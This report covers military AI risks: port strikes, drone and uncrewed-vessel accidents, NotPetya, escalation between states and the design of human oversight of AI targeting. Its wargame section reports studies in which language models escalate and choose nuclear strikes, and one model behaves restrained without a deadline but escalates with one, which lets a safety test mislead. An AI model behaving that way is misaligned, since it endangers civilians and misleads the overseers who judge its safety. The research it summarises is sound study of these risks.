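A severe fuel shortage did not follow at once. WFP (2025), the UN's World Food Programme, reported that the Yemen Petroleum Company said it had enough fuel for an extended period and that Ras Isa was working again in early May. Official fuel prices in Houthi areas were only about 1 per cent higher than a year earlier, although official prices can stay flat during a shortage. Later figures, reported by Yemen Today, ReliefWeb and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Hunger Worsens in Yemen’s Houthi-Controlled Areas, Ports Lose $1.4 Billion*, show a much larger fall in fuel imports:

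| Period | Fuel imports through Red Sea ports | Food imports through Red Sea ports | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2025 | Down 13% on a year earlier | Down 8% on a year earlier | WFP |
| January–November 2025 | Down 28% on a year earlier | Down 13% on a year earlier | Yemen Today |
| January 2026 | 65% below average | Highest in nine years | ReliefWeb |
| January–May 2026 | Down 73% on a year earlier | No figure | Asharq Al-Awsat |

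The attack on Ras Isa explains only part of this, because most of the first period came before it. A US ban on fuel imports through Houthi-held ports took effect on 4 April 2025, and Israel also bombed the ports that spring. The UN's plan for Yemen in 2026, published on Humanitarian Action, attributes shortages of food, fuel and electricity to a combination of port damage, sanctions and import restrictions. The recovery in food imports shows that the ports could still handle a lot of cargo. Fuel imports may have stayed low because of the ban, the damage to fuel facilities or both.

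Asharq Al-Awsat reports that by 2026 more filling stations in Houthi areas were selling low-quality fuel, which was damaging water pumps and power plants. An attack on a fuel terminal can therefore affect the water supply even if no pump or power line is hit, though not all of this harm can be attributed to one attack.

AI's part in the attack is unknown. The Department of War's account does not mention AI, and Central Command (CENTCOM) said during the campaign that it was deliberately limiting what it disclosed. A CENTCOM official said in 2024 that AI had helped identify rocket launchers in Yemen, according to BNN Bloomberg. But a large oil port can be found without AI, and the stated reason for bombing this one was economic. Software might have mattered more in estimating how many people would be there at 9:30 on a Thursday evening.

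### A drone boat capsizes its tug

Uncrewed vehicles can also cause accidental damage. On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an uncrewed US Navy vessel out of a harbour in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the boat's captain, who declined medical attention.

The Navy blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not say whether it came from a person or a technical fault, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Maritime Executive later reported that a person had sent it, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* lists software failures among the reported causes. Both could be true if someone sent the command by mistake and the software failed to block it while the vessel was under tow. Hehir's description of a "rogue drone" that escaped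 human control for three minutes suggests a machine acting on its own, which the Navy's account does not support.

Reuters reported that in a second test weeks later, a drone boat stalled, and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software fault. The two accidents show that an ordinary control fault can be dangerous when no one is aboard to take over, though neither shows that AI misjudged anything.

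### Drones that strayed into other countries

Long-range drones often navigate by satellite signals. Jamming blocks those signals, so a drone loses track of its position, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that can lead it to the wrong place. Small errors also add up over long flights. A drone that flies 1,000 kilometres with its heading off by one degree ends up about 17 kilometres from its target.

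Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted that many between the start of 2025 and May 2026 and considers its figure too low. Few of the drones hit anything important, but some came close to causing serious harm:

- On 25 March 2026 a drone hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station, less than 50 kilometres from a Russian port that Ukraine was attacking. Nobody was hurt and the plant's output was unaffected, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026).
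- On 7 May an oil depot in Rēzekne, Latvia, suffered damage to four tanks. They were empty, and firefighters dealt with only a small smouldering area, Chronicle.lu (2026) reported.
- In August a drone exploded near the Trans-Balkan gas pipeline in Bulgaria. The country's defence chief said that electronic warfare might have diverted it, as Ismail and Demir (2026), in *Bulgarian defense chief says drone crash was not deliberate act against Bulgaria*, reported.

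At least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace in November during Ukrainian strikes on Russia, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026).

Jamming and spoofing are the most likely causes, but investigators have had trouble proving this. The head of Estonia's security service said in March that the Auvere drone was Ukrainian. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports that prosecutors closed the case in October because too little of the drone had survived to establish its origin or exactly what had happened. They found no reason to think anyone had meant to attack Estonia.

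Rēzekne is the only case in which an official has suggested that AI played a part. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' drone centre, noted that two drones had hit the same point. He thought they might carry software that can "spot" the kind of target they were programmed to hit, according to BB.LV's *Why Ukrainian Drones Attacked the Oil Depot in Rezekne* (2026). If so, the software correctly recognised oil tanks, but the drones were in the wrong country. A simple safeguard would be to program drones not to attack when they cannot confirm their position, though an enemy could then prevent attacks by jamming.

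His suggestion is plausible but unproven. Two drones that had the same programmed route and received the same false signals could also have gone astray by the same amount. Examining the drones' software, or their flight data if any survived, could show which explanation is right.

The evidence of AI involvement is firmer for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when a drone with experimental AI targeting exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays the finding from The New York Times. But Russia launched this drone at Ukraine and it had not strayed, so the attack is poor evidence about accidents like those in the Baltic.

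### Malware that spread beyond Ukraine

Military cyber operations can do accidental damage far from their targets. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies through an update to an accounting program. It copied itself between computers and soon reached businesses around the world. It disrupted the Danish shipping company Maersk's port terminals in several countries, and Maersk estimated its losses at up to $300 million. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military.

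The NotPetya malware followed fixed rules and used no AI. Its makers could not stop it once it was released, so human review could have worked only before then. The reviewer would have needed to know which Ukrainian offices shared networks with companies abroad, much as someone reviewing a substation as a target needs to know which pumps it powers.

### Could AI map what depends on a target?

In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski listed helping forces avoid critical infrastructure among the ways AI might reduce civilian harm. There appears to be no public evidence from 2025 or 2026 that any armed force uses AI to trace infrastructure dependencies before a strike, or that anyone has tested how well this would work.

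The idea is close to what targeting staff already do when they look for weak points in an enemy system. The same analysis could identify the pumps and hospitals that would fail along with a substation. An unscrupulous attacker could also use it to cut off a city's water, so a utility might reasonably refuse to share its records.

Developers could test such a tool on past blackouts. For Aden, they could give it only the information available on 26 April 2025 and have it predict which pumping stations and hospitals would lose service, and how soon, when the power station shut down the next day. They could then check its predictions against local records to find what it missed. The test should include places with incomplete records, because those are common in war. If the tool has no data on a hospital's water supply, it should label the connection as unknown, because a blank screen could lead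 the reviewer to assume that the hospital would be safe.

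## Miscalculation between states

Estonia could spend more than six months investigating the drone that hit its Auvere power station, because nobody was hurt. A government that believes missiles are on their way has only minutes. An AI error could draw such a government into a war, or widen an existing one, by four routes:

- False warning: software reports an attack that is not happening, and leaders respond to it.
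- Accidental engagement: a weapon kills people from another country by mistake, and their government thinks it was deliberate.
- Runaway reactions: automated systems on both sides respond to each other before leaders can intervene.
- Bad advice: a system that leaders consult pushes them towards using force.

AI is not known to have caused a war by any of these routes. The evidence comes from older machines and simulations, and it is much stronger for some routes than for others.

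### What Stanislav Petrov knew

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov later recalled that the system gave its alert the highest reliability rating. He correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

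In *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, Kania (2018) attributes Petrov's doubt to his understanding that a real American strike would involve a massive salvo, not a few missiles. Petrov said in later interviews that he also doubted the warning because the system was new, he did not fully trust it, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was not certain, and Kania describes his decision as partly a guess.

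A calculation with invented figures shows how much the number of missiles could matter. Suppose that one alarm in 100 is real, and that as few as five missiles would appear at the start of 2 per cent of real attacks and in 50 per cent of false alarms. Five missiles are then 25 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack, and the chance that the alarm is real falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,500. This inference depends on how the United States would fight a nuclear war, not on what a missile launch looks like from space, so the satellite system could not make it.

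Expectations can also mislead, as they did aboard the Vincennes. Petrov's assumption that a real attack would be large would have been wrong if an enemy had chosen to begin with a small strike. His other reasons for doubting the alarm are easier to build into a warning system. He knew the equipment's weaknesses, and he could see that satellites had reported missiles but radar had not. Software that merges satellite and radar data into a single assessment could hide that discrepancy from a duty officer.

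### Accidents that look deliberate

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame built around an accidental engagement. In the game, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president while an American carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the second half, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and killed some of the militia, and the organisers told the teams that it had not worked as intended.

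Most teams acted aggressively after the accident, even though they knew their own side had made a mistake. By the researchers' classification, about 65 per cent of the teams that had chosen de-escalatory actions before the accident chose aggressive ones afterwards, as did 94 per cent of those that had already been aggressive. The organisers had scripted China's behaviour, so the game does not show how Chinese leaders would have interpreted the deaths.

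In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), language models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each nuclear-level action carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made it more severe than the model had chosen. Only the model that had the accident knew it was one, so its opponent had to respond without that information. At those rates, a side that takes ten such actions has a 40 to 80 per cent chance of at least one accident. Models launched an all-out nuclear attack three times in the tournament, and in two of these cases the model had chosen a less severe action that an accident escalated.

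A government that attacks by accident can explain this to the other side, but it may not be believed, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. Iran, for example, maintained that the USS Vincennes had deliberately shot down its airliner in 1988. Autonomous weapons may make such explanations harder to trust. As malfunctions become more common, a software fault becomes a more believable explanation, which gives a government that attacked on purpose more reason to claim one.

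### Reactions faster than leaders

Suppose two states each answer every hostile move with one that is 20 per cent stronger. After ten responses, the latest is about six times as strong as the original move. Leaders have about ten days to stop the escalation before it reaches that level if people make one response a day, but about ten seconds if software makes one a second.

*Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation* (Vuletić, 2026) describes how escalation might begin when an enemy slightly distorts the data going into an automated detection system. This triggers a defensive reaction, and the effects spread through connected systems before anyone notices the distortion. The article is conceptual and offers no data. Much of the technology exists, since air defences can already fire without a human order and cyber defences have to act quickly. However, there is no public example of two armed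 forces' systems escalating against each other in this way.

The closest real case is the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive share prices down sharply within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's safeguard paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Kania suggests that armed forces design similar "circuit breakers" for areas such as cyber operations. However, nobody can pause two hostile armed forces the way an exchange can pause all its traders. Each side would have to trust that the other's systems would also stop.

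### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied bad advice mostly by letting language models make the decisions themselves. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), a single model played all eight invented nations in each simulation, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack over 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models, ten times in each of three scenarios, and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

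All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. Escalation scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in about 0.2 per cent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 per cent of its actions, once explaining, "We have it! Let's use it."

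The scoring somewhat overstates the general result. Posturing scores 4 and a peaceful gesture −2, so a nation that does one of each counts as escalating. The nuclear attacks do not depend on the scoring, but the models tested are now very old.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral scenario with a small model that had little safety training. Making its output less random cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking it to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result shows that users can control much of the model's behaviour, at least in one model over ten runs. It also implies that a careless or hawkish user could make a model escalate more.

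Payne's tournament used much newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

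In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent of the games. A safety test without a deadline could therefore have made it look restrained.

The rules of the game may partly explain the models' escalation. The side that took the more forceful action in a turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a model playing to win had good reason to escalate. No people played the same game, so it is unclear how much more restrained they would have been.

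*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and largest test. It comes from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision software. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording and asking every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

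The answers were also unstable. They were the same in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The country being advised mattered more than the wording. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this gap may partly reflect real differences in strategy.

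| Test | Rate of nuclear use | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, safety-trained models | 0 to 0.2% | Actions |
| Rivera and colleagues, model without safety training | About 7% | Actions |
| Elbaum and Panter, before any changes | About 0.25% | Actions |
| Payne | 95% | Games in which at least one side used them |
| Jensen and colleagues | Under 2% | Answers to crisis questions |

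These rates are not directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game and only one in a single question. But GPT-5.2 was tested in both of the 2026 studies and looked dangerous in one and cautious in the other, so the design of the test seems to affect the results at least as much as the choice of model.

### Are people more careful?

Lamparth and colleagues gave their Taiwan wargame to three models as well as to the experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9, so the more capable models matched the experts less closely. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two to fire on Chinese vessels. The models also simulated each team's discussions, in which the imaginary officials hardly ever disagreed. Describing all the officials as pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths,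 did not significantly change their decisions.

In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones report the opposite result from a different Taiwan exercise. The human players consistently raised the stakes and signalled their willingness to confront China, while the AI played defensively. The two exercises give no reason to assume that a model will always be more aggressive than the people it advises.

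*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent models with groups of students in four simulations, including crises over Taiwan and Greenland. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of first-round decisions, but only 16 to 33 per cent in the second round. All the models chose more severe actions as the crises went on, as did the students. Yet the models mostly explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, so an official who read only the explanation might not notice how forceful the recommendation was.

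### From a model's choice to a leader's decision

These games can show how a model behaves under a deadline, whether it gives the same answer twice and how easily rewording the question changes its answer, but not what a president would do with its advice. A president might dismiss a recommended nuclear threat at once, or might find the threat more normal because a briefing paper listed it as one of three options.

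The experiments on human users do not show how leaders would respond to AI advice about an opponent. The cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested could check the advice by looking at a picture of the aircraft, but leaders cannot check that way whether an opponent would back down. Leaders also have advisers, allies and their own knowledge of the opponent, which the participants lacked.

When a model's answers vary between runs, an official who already wants to threaten force can also keep asking until it recommends a threat. If it does so in one run out of five, someone who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. The briefing paper that reaches the leader may omit the other answers.

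A better experiment would randomly assign each team of officials a model that tends to recommend force, one that tends to recommend restraint, or no model. If the teams' decisions followed their model's tendency, the simulations would be a serious warning. If experienced teams made similar decisions in all three groups, a model's tendencies would matter less than critics fear.

### How AI could prevent a miscalculation

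People have come close to nuclear war without AI, and software could give them better information. It could compare satellite and radar data faster than a duty officer can, or watch an opponent's bases continuously and report that no missiles have moved and no troops are mobilising. Kania accepts that algorithms could reveal some human biases, and Lamparth and colleagues note that states could use models to explore many more ways of avoiding unintended escalation than human wargames allow.

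The more reliably software detects preparations for an attack, the more reassuring it is when it finds none. Suppose leaders think there is a 5 per cent chance that an opponent is about to attack. If the software would detect 90 per cent of real preparations and finds none, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. If it would detect only half, the chance falls to about 2.6 per cent. These figures assume that the opponent is not hiding its preparations, but a state planning a surprise attack would hide them.

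Better surveillance can also frighten the state being watched. Software that confirms mobile missiles are still in their garrisons can also help to target them, so their owner may feel pressure to disperse or use them early in a crisis. The case for using AI to reassure states is therefore strongest for information that both sides are willing to reveal. There appears to be no published test of whether AI warning tools help leaders judge an opponent more accurately.

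### The people who connect the software to the decision

When an AI system fails, people usually blame its developers or users. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) argues that this overlooks the technical staff who fit AI into an existing organisation. These integrators tell developers how leaders will use the system, teach leaders what its output means, make sure it adds to other intelligence instead of replacing it, and plan for shutting the system down.

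In 1943, Japanese forces trusted their encryption so much that they transmitted the full itinerary of a flight carrying Admiral Yamamoto. The Americans decrypted it and shot down his plane. Müller and colleagues use this example to argue that, with better integration, the users would have learned to transmit as little as possible. An integrator should also catch problems like the misunderstanding at Central Command about what Maven checks.

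They argue that advice on going to war is harder to integrate than encryption because nobody can tell when it has failed. If a state attacks first because software interpreted troop movements as preparations for an invasion, the state will never find out whether the invasion would have come. Integrators could still test the software's interpretations by running it on past crises for which archives now show what each side intended, and counting how often it misclassified an exercise as an attack. There are few such crises, however, and a language model's training data may already include how they ended.

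### Agreements between states

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In August 2026 Jensen and colleagues still counted the United States and China among seven nuclear-armed states that have made some form of this commitment, along with Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states not on the list. The US-China statement is a political commitment rather than a treaty, and it provides for no inspections. Neither government appears to have withdrawn it.

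The statement usefully rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but it covers only the final decision. It does not limit the use of AI in early warning or in the advice that leaders receive. If Petrov had believed the satellites in 1983 and Soviet leaders had retaliated, the decision would still have been under full human control.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. According to Kahn and colleagues, nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. China and Russia were not among them, so the rivals most likely to misread each other did not share these commitments.

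Verification is the main obstacle to stronger agreements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no one can currently verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Software is harder for inspectors to track than missiles because an armed force can change it overnight without any outward sign.

Rules about how drones behave are easier to check than rules about their software, because each side can see whether the other's drones keep their distance without inspecting the code that steers them. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on how their ships and aircraft should act when close to each other, and arranged regular meetings to discuss incidents. A similar agreement could set minimum distances for uncrewed vessels and aircraft, require advance notice of large tests, and name a contact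 on each side to report malfunctions and share the recorded data.

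## How oversight can be designed to catch errors

People who review AI-generated targets need to understand how the system fails and to have information that does not come from it, both of which helped Stanislav Petrov in 1983. They also need time, which Petrov hardly had, and the authority to stop a strike without being penalised.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list, taken from earlier research. An effective overseer has the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted person may lack) and the motivation to do the job properly. Strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another. A reviewer who has plenty of time but sees only the software's own evidence may miss an error, and one who finds it may keep quiet if the commander treats every rejected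 target as obstruction. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that poorly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

Apart from the West Point experiment, the studies in this section tested civilians on tasks such as puzzles, loan applications and medical images. Their results can help identify which designs are worth testing in a military trial, but the percentages will not apply to targeting.

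### Deciding in advance or at the last moment

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that a last-moment human override is the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat. He gives the example of a report that links a threat to a white van, which leaves soldiers to judge every white van by weak cues such as its route and timing. He reasons that a model could in principle use those cues too if they are regular enough to guide a person, and that the person has to judge them while tired, frightened and short of time.

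Any rule for attacking vans must also balance the risk of missing threats against the risk of killing civilians. Santoro thinks senior people should set this balance when they design the system, and operators should watch for signs that the system is failing generally instead of second-guessing each decision. He answers the objection that combat is too unpredictable for this by arguing that a situation strange enough to make a well-trained model fail would probably make a lone operator fail too.

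He makes a good case for moving judgement earlier. A commander who sets the minimum evidence for a target weeks ahead can consult lawyers, test the rule on past cases and apply it to every unit. But one bad rule can then produce hundreds of bad strikes. Someone also has to confirm that the software allows the planned oversight. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) worked through a hypothetical targeting program and found that the Pentagon's process for buying software has no fixed step for verifying this before the program moves from planning to execution.

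Santoro's case against the override applies only to an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses". The helicopter pilots in Uruzgan stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothes, which nobody had mentioned to them. In an unfamiliar situation, it may also be enough for an operator to hold fire and ask for another look, which doesn't require classifying the van better than the model does. Designers can program a system to do the same, but only for the kinds of unfamiliar situations they have thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which is about software agents rather than weapons, argues that testing cannot identify every failure of a flexible system in advance, so people have to supervise it while it runs.

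Watching for general failure would also be too slow to protect the first victims. Suppose a fault raises the share of wrong targets from 1 to 3 per cent. After 100 strikes, an observer who knew whether each target was wrong would expect to see three errors instead of one, but a system without the fault would produce three or more about 8 per cent of the time by chance. Real observers often find out about errors late, if they find out at all. Gaube and colleagues therefore want some people to correct individual outputs and others to look for patterns across many.

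The last check should therefore stay, but it should focus on what has changed since the previous review. A drone operator with live video would struggle to tell whether a building listed as a barracks was ever one, but can often see whether a bus has pulled up outside.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who has already read the suggestion "barracks" will tend to look for signs of a barracks. Such suggestions sway even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct. When later ones were wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

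One remedy is to have people record their own assessment before they see the AI's. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people in Britain two well-known brain-teasers. People working alone got 33.0 per cent right, those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 48.8 per cent, and those invited to try alone first got 66.7 per cent. However, the people who tried first also consulted ChatGPT about twice as often as those who had it from the start. The experiment suggests that an early attempt helps people make better use of good advice. Because ChatGPT's answers were always correct, it did not test whether an early attempt helps people reject bad advice.

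*First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they came first, and much less once people had read the reviews themselves. An AI recommendation might likewise influence a target reviewer less if the reviewer has already looked at the raw image.

Answering first is far from complete protection, though. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about meals for diabetics, first alone and then with AI advice. In 203 cases the person was right and the AI then gave a wrong answer, and in 94 of these (46 per cent) the person switched to a wrong answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays also judged first, but wrong AI feedback still lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. The West Point cadets, who could check the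 advice against a picture, resisted wrong advice much better.

Having people record a judgement before they see the AI's recommendation also has drawbacks. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people who had to decide first became less willing to accept AI recommendations, whether right or wrong. In another study it describes, people under time pressure were faster and about as accurate when they saw the recommendation first. Recording a judgement first therefore suits a fixed building better than a moving missile launcher, which leaves less time to decide.

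The form on which analysts record that judgement should let them say they do not know. In the first two experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI declined to answer 36 and 44 per cent of the time, while those who could ask an AI almost never did. A screen that offers only "approve" and "reject" makes people even less likely to admit uncertainty. A third button, "cannot confirm", would put the target on hold until someone found more evidence. Some staff would use it to avoid hard decisions, but supervisors could detect this by comparing how often reviewers with similar targets choose it.

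### Old records and second sources

For each target, the screen should show when a person last confirmed what the site is used for and what source they relied on. The date the file was last edited can mislead, because someone may have corrected a spelling without checking the building.

Showing the date is probably not enough. According to CNN's sources, commanders approved targets in Iran despite warnings that the intelligence was old. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, describes in Military Times how people can stop noticing such warnings. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, halted so often with obscure error messages that operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Software faults caused six overdoses, three of them fatal, and in one case the operator restarted the machine several times and repeated the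 overdose.

A stronger measure would keep any record past an age limit off the strike list until someone rechecked it. If 2 per cent of sites change use each year, as in the earlier illustration, about 15 per cent of eight-year-old records are wrong, compared with 2 per cent of one-year-old records. A one-year limit for fixed sites would remove most of that error. It would also shorten the list on the first day of a war, use satellite time and leave some real targets off the list when cloud blocks the satellites' view. No armed force appears to have published a trial of such a limit.

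The recheck needs separate data, since a second reader of the same faulty record repeats its mistake. Software can help by tracing each piece of evidence to its origin, so that a reviewer can see when three reports all come from the same source. The second analyst should also work without knowing the first one's conclusion. Having a second person search the same image is less certain to help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) notes that using two searchers reduced missed targets in one experiment but brought no improvement in another. Separate sources take staff time to check and may not exist for some buildings.

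### Confidence scores and explanations

Having an AI explain its answers can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 27 people solving visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent. After they also saw its explanation, their accuracy was 48.8 per cent, but their confidence had risen from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

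*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, supports the same conclusion. Some of the researchers were from the US Army Research Laboratory, but the 320 participants were civilians who took part online. They predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Written explanations did not make them more accurate. Neutrally worded ones made them follow the AI more often, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came when the AI was wrong.

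Explanations did help in one of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, which used logic questions from the US law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5 per cent of its errors, while those who also saw its reasoning corrected 47.5 per cent. This is probably because readers can check each step of a verbal argument against the question, but have little to check in a fluent description of a visual pattern.

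The type of explanation matters too. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide on loan applications. Explanations that listed the most influential factors did not improve accuracy. Accuracy did improve when explanations described what would have had to be different for the AI to change its answer, although people found these explanations harder to understand.

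For a proposed target, a useful explanation would be "without the 2018 report, this building would not be on the list", because it tells the reviewer which document to check. A paragraph on why the roof resembles a barracks would mostly reassure the reviewer.

Showing people an AI's confidence scores has had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that displaying the AI's confidence improved people's decisions about meals, while having the AI ask them thought-provoking questions did not, but each version had only 18 participants. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzles, people who saw the AI's probability for every option corrected 37.5 per cent of its errors, compared with 16.2 per cent for those who saw a written explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. Cau and Spano found that a high score made people rely more on the AI and think less hard. This saves effort when the score is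 reliable, but it could be dangerous in targeting, because an image score does not reflect the age of the record behind the target. Separate indicators for the image, the location and the claimed use would at least show reviewers which of these nobody has verified.

Asking users whether a design helped is a poor way to choose between designs, because a design can make users more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new screen that set out an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians tended to be more confident with AI support, but their confidence did not vary with whether the AI was right.

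### Workload, planted errors and training

Faas and colleagues gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. That is sensible for exam marking, but in targeting, an error in an unchecked case can kill people. The alternative is to limit how many targets each reviewer handles, which requires more staff or fewer strikes.

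Planners should allow for the possibility that AI may not shorten human review. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), both doctors who read the scans took longer with AI. The junior doctor's median time rose from 107 to 122 seconds and the senior doctor's from 89 to 103, presumably because they had to check the AI's findings as well as the scan.

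Even with a lighter workload, reviewers may still lose attention. Dickerson calls a job that consists only of approving a machine's actions a design failure, because attention drifts and skills decay. Reviewers who spend part of each week building target files by hand would keep the skills they need to question the files the software produces.

An organisation can plant errors to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes secretly inserting mistakes into an AI's output and seeing whether users reject them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a similar practice already used at airports, where software adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of real luggage to measure screeners' performance and give them regular feedback.

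Planting errors can improve vigilance as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had students search for rare letters on a screen. Adding trials with planted letters raised detection of the real ones from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent without increasing false alarms. But in another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that was never planted. A force that plants only mislabelled trucks should therefore not expect its staff to become better at noticing schools. The planted trials also made up a quarter of the total, far more than a busy targeting cell could accept, so the gain there might be smaller.

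Reviewers do not always act on the errors they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44 per cent of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of correct ratings, but they often disagreed with a planted error without changing their own rating. In a targeting cell, any reviewer's objection should therefore automatically pause action on the target until a different person clears it. Supervisors would also need to count how many valid targets each reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who objected to everything would catch every planted error.

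Planting false targets in a live system could lead to a real strike, so the software must make it impossible to assign a weapon to one, even if every reviewer approves it. Testing on a copy of the system is safer but less realistic, since staff may guess that it is a drill. Either test is more informative than a checklist. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) gives examples of checklist items, such as whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer knows that people tend to overtrust AI. A system could pass both checks even if its reviewers missed every error.

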